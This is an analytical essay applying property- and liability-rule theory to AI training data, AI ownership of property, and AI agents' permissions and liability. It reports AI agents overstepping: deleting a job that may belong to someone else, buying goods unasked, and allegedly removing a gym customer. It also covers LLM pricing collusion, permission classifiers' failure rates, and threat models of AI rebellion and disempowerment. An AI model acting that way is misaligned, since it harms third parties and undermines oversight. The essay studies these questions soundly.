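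Calabresi and Melamed's distinction between the thief and the driver divides these cases fairly well. A developer can find News Corp or Warner as easily as a thief can find the owner of a bicycle, but it can't find everyone who wrote an anonymous web page. The existing deals are therefore good evidence that some owners can license their work, but weak evidence that all can.

| Regime | Who decides | What the holder receives | Latest position |
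|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use | The developer | Nothing | American courts are divided. In March 2026 the White House called training fair use but left the question to judges |
| Opt-in | The holder | A negotiated price | A Senate bill of July 2025 would make developers liable unless they have explicit consent |
| Opt-out | The developer, until the holder objects | Nothing, or a negotiated price after objecting | EU law since 2019. Britain retreated from a similar plan in March 2026 |
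| Compulsory licence | The developer | An official royalty | An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025 |

Opt-in is a property rule, and its effect depends on when a rights holder can enforce it. Before training, a developer can leave out a book whose author refuses. After training, removing the book may require retraining the model, so an author with an injunction could demand a large part of that cost, as the patent owner did in the phone example.

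Under an opt-out system, holders can veto a use only by opting out. Opting out is easy for a newspaper with a technical staff and one website, but much harder for a photographer whose pictures appear on thousands of other people's pages. Jurcys and Fenwick report criticism that the European system does little for individual creators and burdens developers. In January 2026, members of the European Parliament pushed for a presumption against training without compensation, which would make developers show what they had used.

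India's proposal is the clearest liability rule of the four. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and holders could not refuse. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a share of the revenue from the AI system, and a single body would collect and distribute it. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and preferred an exception with an opt-out.

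Charging developers a share of revenue partly addresses the worry about rich takers, because a successful developer pays more and a new one pays little. But the payment each author receives may not be close to that author's loss. At a rate of 1%, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million, or $10 per work if it were split equally among ten million works. Each author would get the same $10, whether they would have refused any price or given the book away.

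Requiring consent also favors the richest developers, since they can best afford to buy it. OpenAI could pay News Corp's price. Three students founded ROSS, and Thomson Reuters, one of the largest legal publishers in the world, had no reason to license its headnotes to a company that wanted to take its customers.

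## Voluntary purchase by AI systems, and limits on what may be sold

A consent requirement protected Thomson Reuters from ROSS, but it doesn't limit how much Thomson Reuters, or anyone else, may buy from willing sellers, because a property rule lets each holder block only the sale of their own property.

### A hundred farms and one canal

Suppose 100 farms in a dry valley share a canal. Each farm has one vote in the company that runs the canal and sets the price of water. (In 1973 the US Supreme Court upheld similar voting rules in a California water district, where only landowners voted, in proportion to the value of their land.) Each farm is worth $100,000 to its owner and to any buyer with no influence over the canal. A buyer offers $120,000 a farm, and 51 owners accept.

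The buyer now controls the canal company and raises the price of water. This costs each of the other 49 farmers $60,000, but only $40,000 of that reaches the buyer, because the farmers leave some of their land dry.

| | Each | In total |
|---|---|---|
| 51 farmers who sold | +$20,000 | +$1,020,000 |
| 49 farmers who stayed | −$60,000 | −$2,940,000 |
| The buyer | | +$940,000 |

Every sale left its buyer and seller better off, but the sales together caused a net loss of $980,000 across the valley and the buyer. If the farmers had voted beforehand, they would have refused to let one buyer acquire a majority, because a farmer with a 51% chance of selling and a 49% chance of staying would expect to lose $19,200.

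The farmers decide one at a time, however, and most of the harm from each sale falls on others. The pressure to sell grows once they expect the buyer to succeed. A farm that stays behind will be worth only $40,000, so its owner might accept $50,000 for land that was worth twice that. The 15 attached farmers on the pipeline route faced similar pressure, but there the company could eventually take the land, while here every sale is voluntary. Holdouts can't stop the buyer, because any 51 farms will do.

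### Grounds for forbidding a sale

The first reason Calabresi and Melamed give why a state might forbid a sale between willing parties is harm to others. If Taney sells his land to a polluter named Chase, the neighbours suffer, and there are too many of them to organise and pay Taney not to sell. The state could instead tax such sales by the amount of the neighbours' loss. But if the loss is so large that no polluter would pay the tax, a ban is cheaper because it saves the expense of calculating the loss. The canal is such a case, because control of it brings in only $1.96 million and costs the remaining farmers $2.94 million, so no buyer would pay a tax equal to the harm.

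Some harms have no price that people would accept as objective, such as the distress someone may feel when others sell themselves into slavery or die after selling a kidney. Calabresi and Melamed call such harms "moralisms" and think the state must either ignore them or forbid the sale.

Two more reasons for limiting sales concern the seller. People may want to bind themselves against later temptation, as Ulysses did at the mast, and Calabresi and Melamed see a bill of rights the same way. Paternalism goes further, since it lets others overrule a seller they think unable to judge, such as a child.

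The remaining reason for banning a sale is distribution, since any ban makes some people richer and others poorer. Calabresi and Melamed warn that this can be the hidden motive for a ban defended on nobler grounds. For example, a suburb may preserve open space in the name of the poor while keeping its houses too expensive for them. A ban on AI buyers would deserve the same suspicion, because landowners would lose their highest bidders and human buyers would get cheaper land.

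### The buyer, the thing and the total

In a 1985 article, *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights*, the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman divided inalienability more finely. The law can restrict who may hold a thing, and it can separately restrict how the holder may pass it on. Sales and gifts need not follow the same rule:

| | Gifts allowed | Gifts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed | A bicycle | The assets of a debtor who can't pay creditors |
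| Sales forbidden | A kidney | A vote |

Some states restrict who may own farmland. Iowa bars most foreign buyers, while Wisconsin generally lets them own up to 640 acres. A foreign buyer could set up a local company to get around these limits, so both states look at who owns the company. Wisconsin treats a company as foreign if foreigners own more than 20% of it. It is harder to catch a local resident who buys land with a foreigner's money and then does as the foreigner asks, because the deed shows the resident's name and officials would have to discover the private agreement.

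A ban on selling votes limits what may be sold, whoever the buyer is. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and a company wants a permit that would cost each of them $300. It could buy 5,001 votes at $50 each for about $250,000. A voter with a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result faces an expected loss of only 30 cents by selling, so $50 looks generous. But if enough people sell, the voters lose $3 million between them. American federal law punishes both the buyer and the seller of a vote. Buying through a proxy helps little, because the ban covers every buyer. A secret ballot also makes it hard for sellers to prove that they voted as promised. The company can still lawfully spend the money on advertising or buy the local newspaper.

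Merger control comes closest to limiting the total a buyer may acquire. American law forbids an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition, whoever the buyer is. Companies can try to avoid officials' notice by growing through small purchases. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued an anaesthesia company, alleging that it had bought more than a dozen practices in Texas one after another and then raised prices. Guidelines that American agencies issued that year let officials examine a series of purchases together.

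Even so, merger control measures power within a market, so a buyer with 5% of a region's farmland, 5% of its power stations and 5% of its newspapers would probably cause no alarm in any of the three. The farmers could use a simpler rule that caps each holder at ten votes, however many farms it owns. The buyer would then need at least five helpers who seemed independent.

### The case for letting AI systems own property

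None of these examples requires the buyer to be an AI. At present an AI system can't buy anything in its own name, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this is dangerous, because an AI with goals of its own and no lawful way to pursue them would have strong reasons to attack people before they shut it down.

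Their argument comes from game theory, and a simplified version with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose that peace is worth 50 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 70 to the attacker and leaves the victim with nothing, and if both attack, each ends up with 20. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Now suppose that both sides can own property and enforce contracts, which lets them trade, and that trade is worth another 10 a year to each for five years. Peace is now worth 100 to each, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

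Voluntary purchase works only as long as people have something to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to do without that assumption. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could easily win a war or change the constitution. His main answer is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. AI systems with property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, since any of them might be next. This would hold even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely on what they owned.

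Assadi also argues that letting AI systems keep their wages would give developers a stronger commercial reason to get the systems' goals right, because a developer would recover its costs only if it trained systems that wanted to repay it.

He concedes that the argument fails if one AI outgrows everybody else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property law among themselves. He gives a runaway improvement in AI software only a 5–10% chance, an estimate from around the start of 2026 that now looks low. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI systems left to build their own successors could outpace human control (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

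### Influence lost by ordinary steps

Assadi's argument is about theft, but people's share of wealth can also shrink without it. Suppose people own $90 trillion and AI systems own $10 trillion, and everything earns 5% a year. If people spend all their income and AI systems reinvest all of theirs, the two groups own equal amounts after about 45 years. If people reinvest half, it takes about 91 years. People are no poorer in either case, but as their share shrinks, they will find it harder to outbid AI systems for anything in fixed supply, such as land.

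Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can lose influence even if no AI rebels or breaks a law. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company might replace its staff with AI only because its competitors have. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, and those companies can spend their profits on shaping its laws.

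States that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway isn't, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that the outcome depends on the institutions in place before the money arrives.

If a few people owned all the AI companies, everyone else would lose the same bargaining power, even if AI systems owned nothing. A ban on AI property would therefore remove only one route to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

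The two sides' arguments also have opposite implications for how much an AI should own. If a rebellion has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 billion in assets and a failed rebel loses everything, an AI would gain on average by rebelling only if it owned less than $100 million. On Assadi's argument, AIs should therefore have substantial holdings. But wealth may also make a rebellion more likely to succeed, and if the chance rises to one in five, an AI would need more than $200 million for peace to be the better choice. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson raises the related worry that the systems most interested in money would end up with most of it.

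### Which bans exist

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they can't be conscious, or both. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that four states had enacted such a bill by September.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies AI systems legal personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
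| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the word "person" in state law | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny personhood | Passed the House in March 2026, not enacted |
| Ohio, Missouri, Wisconsin | Would also bar AI systems from owning property | Not enacted |

The bills that mention property by name are not in force. Ohio's would also keep AI systems out of leadership positions in businesses (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It was still in a House committee in April 2026, and in November *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state would probably pass no AI rules before the legislators' December deadline. Kentucky may be next, with a bill that would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

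The four enacted laws change little for now, because AI systems already couldn't own property. According to AI Frontiers, the laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. Idaho's and Utah's laws also bind agencies and lawmakers, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), although a later legislature could presumably repeal them.

Several sponsors give religious reasons. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett, for example, appeals to the belief that only humans are made in God's image. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms this is a moralism, and evidence about rebellion or economic growth is unlikely to change it. Another reason, the risk that AI systems will accumulate wealth, concerns harm to third parties, so its strength depends on evidence.

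Argentina may go the other way. In 2026 President Javier Milei proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own companies, as Pearson reports.

### Companies and human proxies

A ban on AI ownership restricts who may buy, so it has the same weakness as Iowa's farmland law. A company is already a legal person that can own land, and the enacted laws don't address whether an AI may run one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose companies run by AIs. Each "A-corp" would have AI managers and identifiable human owners, and would sign everything it did with a digital certificate, so that officials could trace a purchase to those owners.

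Existing law puts some obstacles in the way of purchases by AI systems. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But a human director can approve whatever an AI recommends, which would also get around Ohio's proposed ban on AI leadership. Looking through the company to its owners, as Wisconsin does with farmland, doesn't help if the owners are human and only the decisions come from an AI.

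An AI could also do without a company by paying a person to act for it. Pearson points out that if an AI agent can pay someone to buy hardware, it can pay someone to open a bank account. Laws that treat AI agents differently from people are generally hard to enforce when each can act for the other.

A cap on the total depends less on who the buyer is. If no holder may cast more than ten canal votes, officials don't have to decide whether an AI or a person chose to buy the farms. They still have to notice when separate holders act together, and AI systems may make this harder. People who front for a buyer can quarrel, reveal the arrangement or demand more money, but a thousand copies of one AI, each running a small company with a different human owner, might pursue the same plan without exchanging a message. A-corps would give officials a clear unit to count, but a cap based on owners would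 miss copies that share a goal.

For this reason a cap probably works best when it applies to something officials can count directly, such as canal votes, and when holders must show that they are independent of one another. Honest farmers would have to show this too, so the requirement makes sense only for assets that give their owner power over other people.

### Who owns an AI that nobody can trace

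All these limits assume that officials can find somebody behind the AI. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers what happens when they can't. He imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects payment. If the record of its owner disappears, the program keeps running, and nobody pays tax on the profit.

This gives people a reason to lose the record on purpose. Suppose two programs each spend $30 to prepare a tax return. One has a known owner who pays a 25% tax on profits. If it charges $50, the owner keeps $15 of the $20 profit. The other has no owner and pays no tax, so it also keeps $15 if it charges only $45. Over time, it could drive the taxed program out of business.

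The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns agents that other agents create without instructions. Fagan would instead apply two old rules of property law. If officials can trace an AI to its originator, or to a server that only one person uses, it would belong to that person by *accession*, the rule that gives the owner of a thing whatever grows out of it. If it runs untraceably on a large cloud service, it would belong by *first possession* to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, as a wild animal belongs to its captor. The new owner would owe tax on the AI's income. If an AI isn't worth capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty for it.

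First possession gives people a reason to look for ownerless AI systems, but it also rewards breaking into them. Someone searching can't always tell an abandoned program from a private one, and may choose not to find out. The rule could also concentrate ownership further, because the companies best able to find and decrypt such programs probably already own the most computing power. An AI that nobody can trace may also have hired people to hold its assets, in which case capturing the software might not recover what it had bought.

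### Handing over decisions for nothing

People can also give control away without selling anything. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether they should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once that is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited earlier remarks in which Amodei favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and a 2024 essay in which he described a possible economy where AI systems decide how to distribute resources. The AI systems could do this without owning the resources.

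Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also argued for keeping people in control. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro reports that Amodei accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also said that rivals who talked about human control were building much the same products.

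In Rose-Ackerman's terms, Amodei's distinction limits what may be transferred: people may give an AI a task but not the power to govern. The distinction is clear enough for a single task but less clear for many. A city might reasonably let an AI time its traffic lights, then schedule its buses, assess its property taxes and choose which streets to repair. No single step hands over the government, but after the last one the council may have little left to decide. The farmers also lost the canal step by step, though the buyer paid them.

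Unlike a sale, a delegation is something the city can legally take back, but in practice it can do so only if someone still knows how to do the work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand the finance, politics and science around them. To be able to run its own buses again, a city has to keep paying some people who know how, even in years when the AI does it better.

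## AI agents that must ask first

Suppose the city's AI plans to send buses through a car park owned by a supermarket, to save three minutes a trip. The council approves the route, but under a property rule the supermarket can still refuse. An AI agent that gives other people's holdings this protection needs approval for its actions from its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, and consent from the holder of anything it uses or takes.

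People can easily mistake a user's approval for the owner's consent. If a user tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and then approves the deletion of a colleague's files, the user is the taker and the colleague hasn't agreed to anything. In most of their permission steps, today's agents ask only the principal.

### How an agent asks its principal

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer, used to ask the user by default before every file edit and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could also grant standing permissions by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule in a settings file, and could withdraw a rule by deleting it.

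In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, does most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of scrutiny:

- The agent may read and search files freely, and may do whatever a narrow standing permission allows.
- It may edit files inside the current project, because the user can review those changes and undo them.
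- The classifier checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and if no user is available, it stops. Auto mode also suspends any standing permission broad enough to allow almost any command, and restores it when the user leaves auto mode.

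Some default blocks protect third parties. For example, the classifier is supposed to stop the agent from changing shared resources or jobs it didn't create. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it might have belonged to someone else. But a clear instruction from the user can apparently lift most of these blocks, and nobody contacts the job's owner.

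### How quickly approval becomes a habit

When Claude Code asked before each action, users approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and in each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

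The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. They were working in a test environment, though, and might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users had chosen their own mode and may have differed in other ways. (Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption.)

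Many users had already given up their veto. By June 2026, about 48% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing permission that allowed practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An agent that asks about everything can therefore lead users to stop requiring it to ask at all.

People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may have rejected some plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people think harder about one question on a whole plan than about a hundred questions on its steps.

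In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about two a day for an agent that takes 500. But it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

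Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's work himself when it touches other teams. This seems a sensible way to ration his attention. A mistake in his own code mostly hurts him, whereas the other teams have no say in how carefully he supervises his agent.

### Harm and consent in developers' rules

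In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic separates Claude's principals (Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users) from everyone else. Claude takes instructions only from principals but should still care about other people. If it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Like a conscientious professional, it should stay within what a client has authorised and not harm or deceive third parties for the client. It should also be especially cautious before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

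OpenAI addresses similar issues in the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the spec, a model working on its own should keep to a scope agreed with the user, including which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. It should keep harmful side effects small, and check with the user if it isn't sure a side effect is acceptable.

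In those versions, neither company has a general rule that an agent must ask everyone whose property it affects. A rule against harming third parties protects them less than a rule that requires their consent. Steenberg's trip across the Jacques' snowy field did no measurable damage, so an agent that checked only for harm might have approved it. If the agent had needed their consent, it would have stopped when Harvey Jacque said no.

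### What agency law adds

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has dealt with unclear instructions for centuries. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has asked for, including *implied authority* to do whatever the task reasonably requires. For example, an agent asked to sell the owner's car may usually let buyers test-drive it. The classifier's mistakes about consent are mostly mistakes about implied authority. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal who leads outsiders to believe that an agent has authority may also have to honour a deal they never approved.

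Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, how often it should ask for the user's consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. Implied authority gives a starting point, since few users would want the agent to risk the entire sum on one product without asking. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on software that acts much faster than people and makes decisions they can't interpret.

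None of this authority extends to other people's property, because a principal can't authorise what the principal has no right to do. If a landowner sends a gardener to cut down a neighbour's tree, the neighbour can usually sue the gardener as well as the landowner, so the gardener has a reason to ask whose tree it is. An AI agent can't be sued and has no money to lose, so that check disappears unless the law makes the user or the developer liable, or the developer trains the agent to ask.

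Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They use the law to identify harms to avoid, and look to engineering to prevent them. One remedy is the API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. An airline's API might let an agent search for flights and book a seat but offer no way to change another passenger's booking. The airline decides in advance what it consents to, and the agent can't exceed those terms however it interprets its instructions. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. That would protect the principal, but the more loyal an agent is, the more willing it may be to use a stranger's car park without asking when that helps the principal.

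An API protects a holder only if agents have to use it. Many agents now use websites as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking.

### May an agent enter a shop that refuses it?

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. As it shops, it sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that such agents could not enter its store. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity called the threat bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), and Amazon sued in November.

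In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred an AI shopping assistant from Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar state law. Users had let the assistant into their accounts, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought this made no difference because Amazon had not given its permission.

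On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that here the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling legally and technically right.

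Because the judges decided the case on the meaning of "access", they did not need to decide whether a user's permission can substitute for the owner's. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

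Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the shops Muse could visit. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

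Amazon can still keep out any agent it recognises, so a lot depends on whether agents must identify themselves. Comet's assistant doesn't send the label that would identify it to Amazon as an agent. Under Calabresi and Melamed's distinction between the thief and the driver, Perplexity has a weak excuse for not getting permission, because it knew whose site it was, could easily have asked, and had already been refused by Amazon.

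The best answer to this is that customers are welcome on Amazon's site and could ask a friend to shop for them, so a customer who uses an AI assistant takes nothing new. Amazon also complains that agents skip its personalised suggestions, and it sells AI agents of its own, so its veto may protect its sales as much as its computers. A legislature could borrow from antitrust law's approach to essential facilities and require agents to identify themselves to every shop, but let only shops without market power turn them away.

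### When asking costs almost nothing

The usual argument for liability rules is that bargaining costs too much. That argument is much weaker if a taker's AI agent can find the holder's agent and settle terms in a second. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to greatly reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side knows only its own value, no voluntary bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, where gains and harms range from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure completes a deal only when the taker's value exceeds the holder's by at least $25.

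| Arrangement | Average net gain per pair |
|---|---|
| Holder has a veto, no bargaining | $0 |
| Taker may pay a set price of $50, no bargaining | $12.50 |
| Holder has a veto, best possible bargaining | $14.06 |
| Every worthwhile transfer happens | $16.67 |

If bargaining costs each pair more than $1.56, the set price does better than the veto. Two people could hardly exchange a few letters for that, but two agents might settle the matter for a few cents, and the veto would then do better. Its advantage would be small, however, and depends on the agents bargaining as well as anyone could. Agents might also bargain around the set price, which would improve the results under that rule too.

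Faster agents don't remove the $25 gap, because the gap comes from bluffing, and a principal who wants a good price will tell the agent to bluff.

Cheap messages also don't prevent holdouts. Suppose a factory needs the consent of 10,000 neighbours. Asking them all would cost $500,000 at $50 each, but only $500 at five cents each. But even if each neighbour independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000. The factory would still need something like the pipeline's 90% threshold, or an official price.

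People also have to tell their agents what they want. Few homeowners have put a price on a quiet evening. An agent could estimate one from what its owner spends, but if the endowment effect is real, the agent might sell for too little. If it asks about every offer instead, the owner may soon approve offers as automatically as programmers approved commands. The owner could give a standing instruction, such as to accept any offer above $500. This works much like Fennell's self-made option, except that the owner can change the price at any time. Some owners, like the Jacques, would need a way to say that a thing isn't for sale.

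A skilled agent could also leave a holder with very little gain. If the agent of Nozick's film company infers from public records and the tone of a few messages that the garden's owner would accept $500, it can offer $505. The owner has consented, but is only $5 better off than with bare compensation. An equally good agent on the owner's side would help, though the film company can probably afford a better one than the owner can.

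Agents for different sellers may raise prices together. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to collude. If the thousand owners of Guidacres all used the same model, the town might in effect face a single seller.

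When asking is free, people will also ask far more often. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion. A supermarket might receive thousands of requests a day to use its car park. It could have its own agent answer them, or charge a few cents to read each one. A small shop might do neither, so silence would have to count as a refusal. Otherwise takers could send a million requests and use whatever owners didn't have time to refuse.

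## AI agents that act first and compensate

If silence counts as a refusal, an agent can't do anything that affects people who don't answer, and most useful activities affect strangers a little. Suppose a delivery drone flies over 3,000 homes in a town. The noise costs each household a tenth of a cent, or $3 in total, and the delivery is worth $8 to the customer. Asking every household would cost $150 even at five cents each, and each refusal would mean another route and more messages. Under a liability rule, the agent flying the drone could make the delivery and pay $3 into a fund for the town.

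In other cases, an agent has no time to ask before it affects someone. An agent that manages a block of flats may find at 3 a.m. that a pipe has burst, and that the only working valve also cuts off the water to the bakery next door. Nobody can ask permission for a mistake either, so even an agent that always asks will occasionally delete the wrong file. People already deal with car accidents by paying compensation afterwards.

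Even agents that ask first will need some way to pay for accidents. Supporters of liability rules can argue that if society has to build a compensation system anyway, agents might as well use it more often and spare people some of the requests they would otherwise approve out of habit.

### What compensation requires

Before the victim of a car accident gets any money, they have to notice the dent, trace the owner through the number plate, and have a garage price the repair. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that New Jersey and New York also had funds for victims whose injurers couldn't pay.

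Harm caused by AI agents can be difficult even to notice. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes several cases, including one from February 2025 in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs for a *Washington Post* reporter without his permission. The reporter could see that $31.43 of his money was gone, but someone other than the agent's user is less likely to find out about a loss. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly removed another customer to make room, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. That customer might easily have blamed the gym. Most small losses will go uncompensated unless agents report them.

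To be compensated, a rights holder must find out whose agent did the taking. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI to speed up a slow internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan. An A-corp, a company with human owners and AI managers, would have digital certificates that connect each action to a human owner. It would also hold assets, and if a court seized them, the AI managers would lose resources they needed for their own goals.

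Somebody also has to value the loss, even when it isn't clear that the agent caused it. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a method from medical malpractice law and multiplying the harm by the probability that the wrongful act caused it. If an agent wrongly cancels a job interview, and the applicant had a 20% chance of getting a job worth $50,000, the damages would be $10,000.

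The agent's principal is the obvious payer. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that principals can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. They can also be *vicariously* liable, as employers are for wrongs their employees commit at work. In another of Haykel's cases, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot misled a passenger about a discount. If the principal might not have the money, the law could require insurance or a bond, a sum the principal deposits before the agent starts work.

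A no-fault fund could replace some of these steps. It would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. But principals would have little reason to be careful unless their contributions rose with the harm their agents caused.

### What exists in 2026

Insurers are selling new policies that cover AI agents while removing that cover from ordinary policies. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. In November the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses that use agents. Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026) says the policy may cover outsiders' claims over property damage or copyright infringement. Cowbell considers how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they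 have and what controls they are under.

Such a policy covers accidental takings, in which an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. It doesn't license agents to take and pay. Insurers usually refuse to cover harm that a customer causes on purpose, so a business that told its agent to take whatever it could afford might struggle to get insurance.

The law doesn't provide a full liability rule for AI agents either. That would require *strict liability*, under which the holder is paid without proving that anyone was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without it, holders would have to prove negligence and might get nothing when a careful developer's agent caused a loss, which is closer to Calabresi and Melamed's rule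 three than to rule two.

An EU directive due to apply from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective AI software. Herbosch thinks existing American law can handle today's AI agents with some adjustments, such as strict liability for developers whose poor training data causes harm. But he accepts that victims struggle to prove negligence and causation in AI cases.

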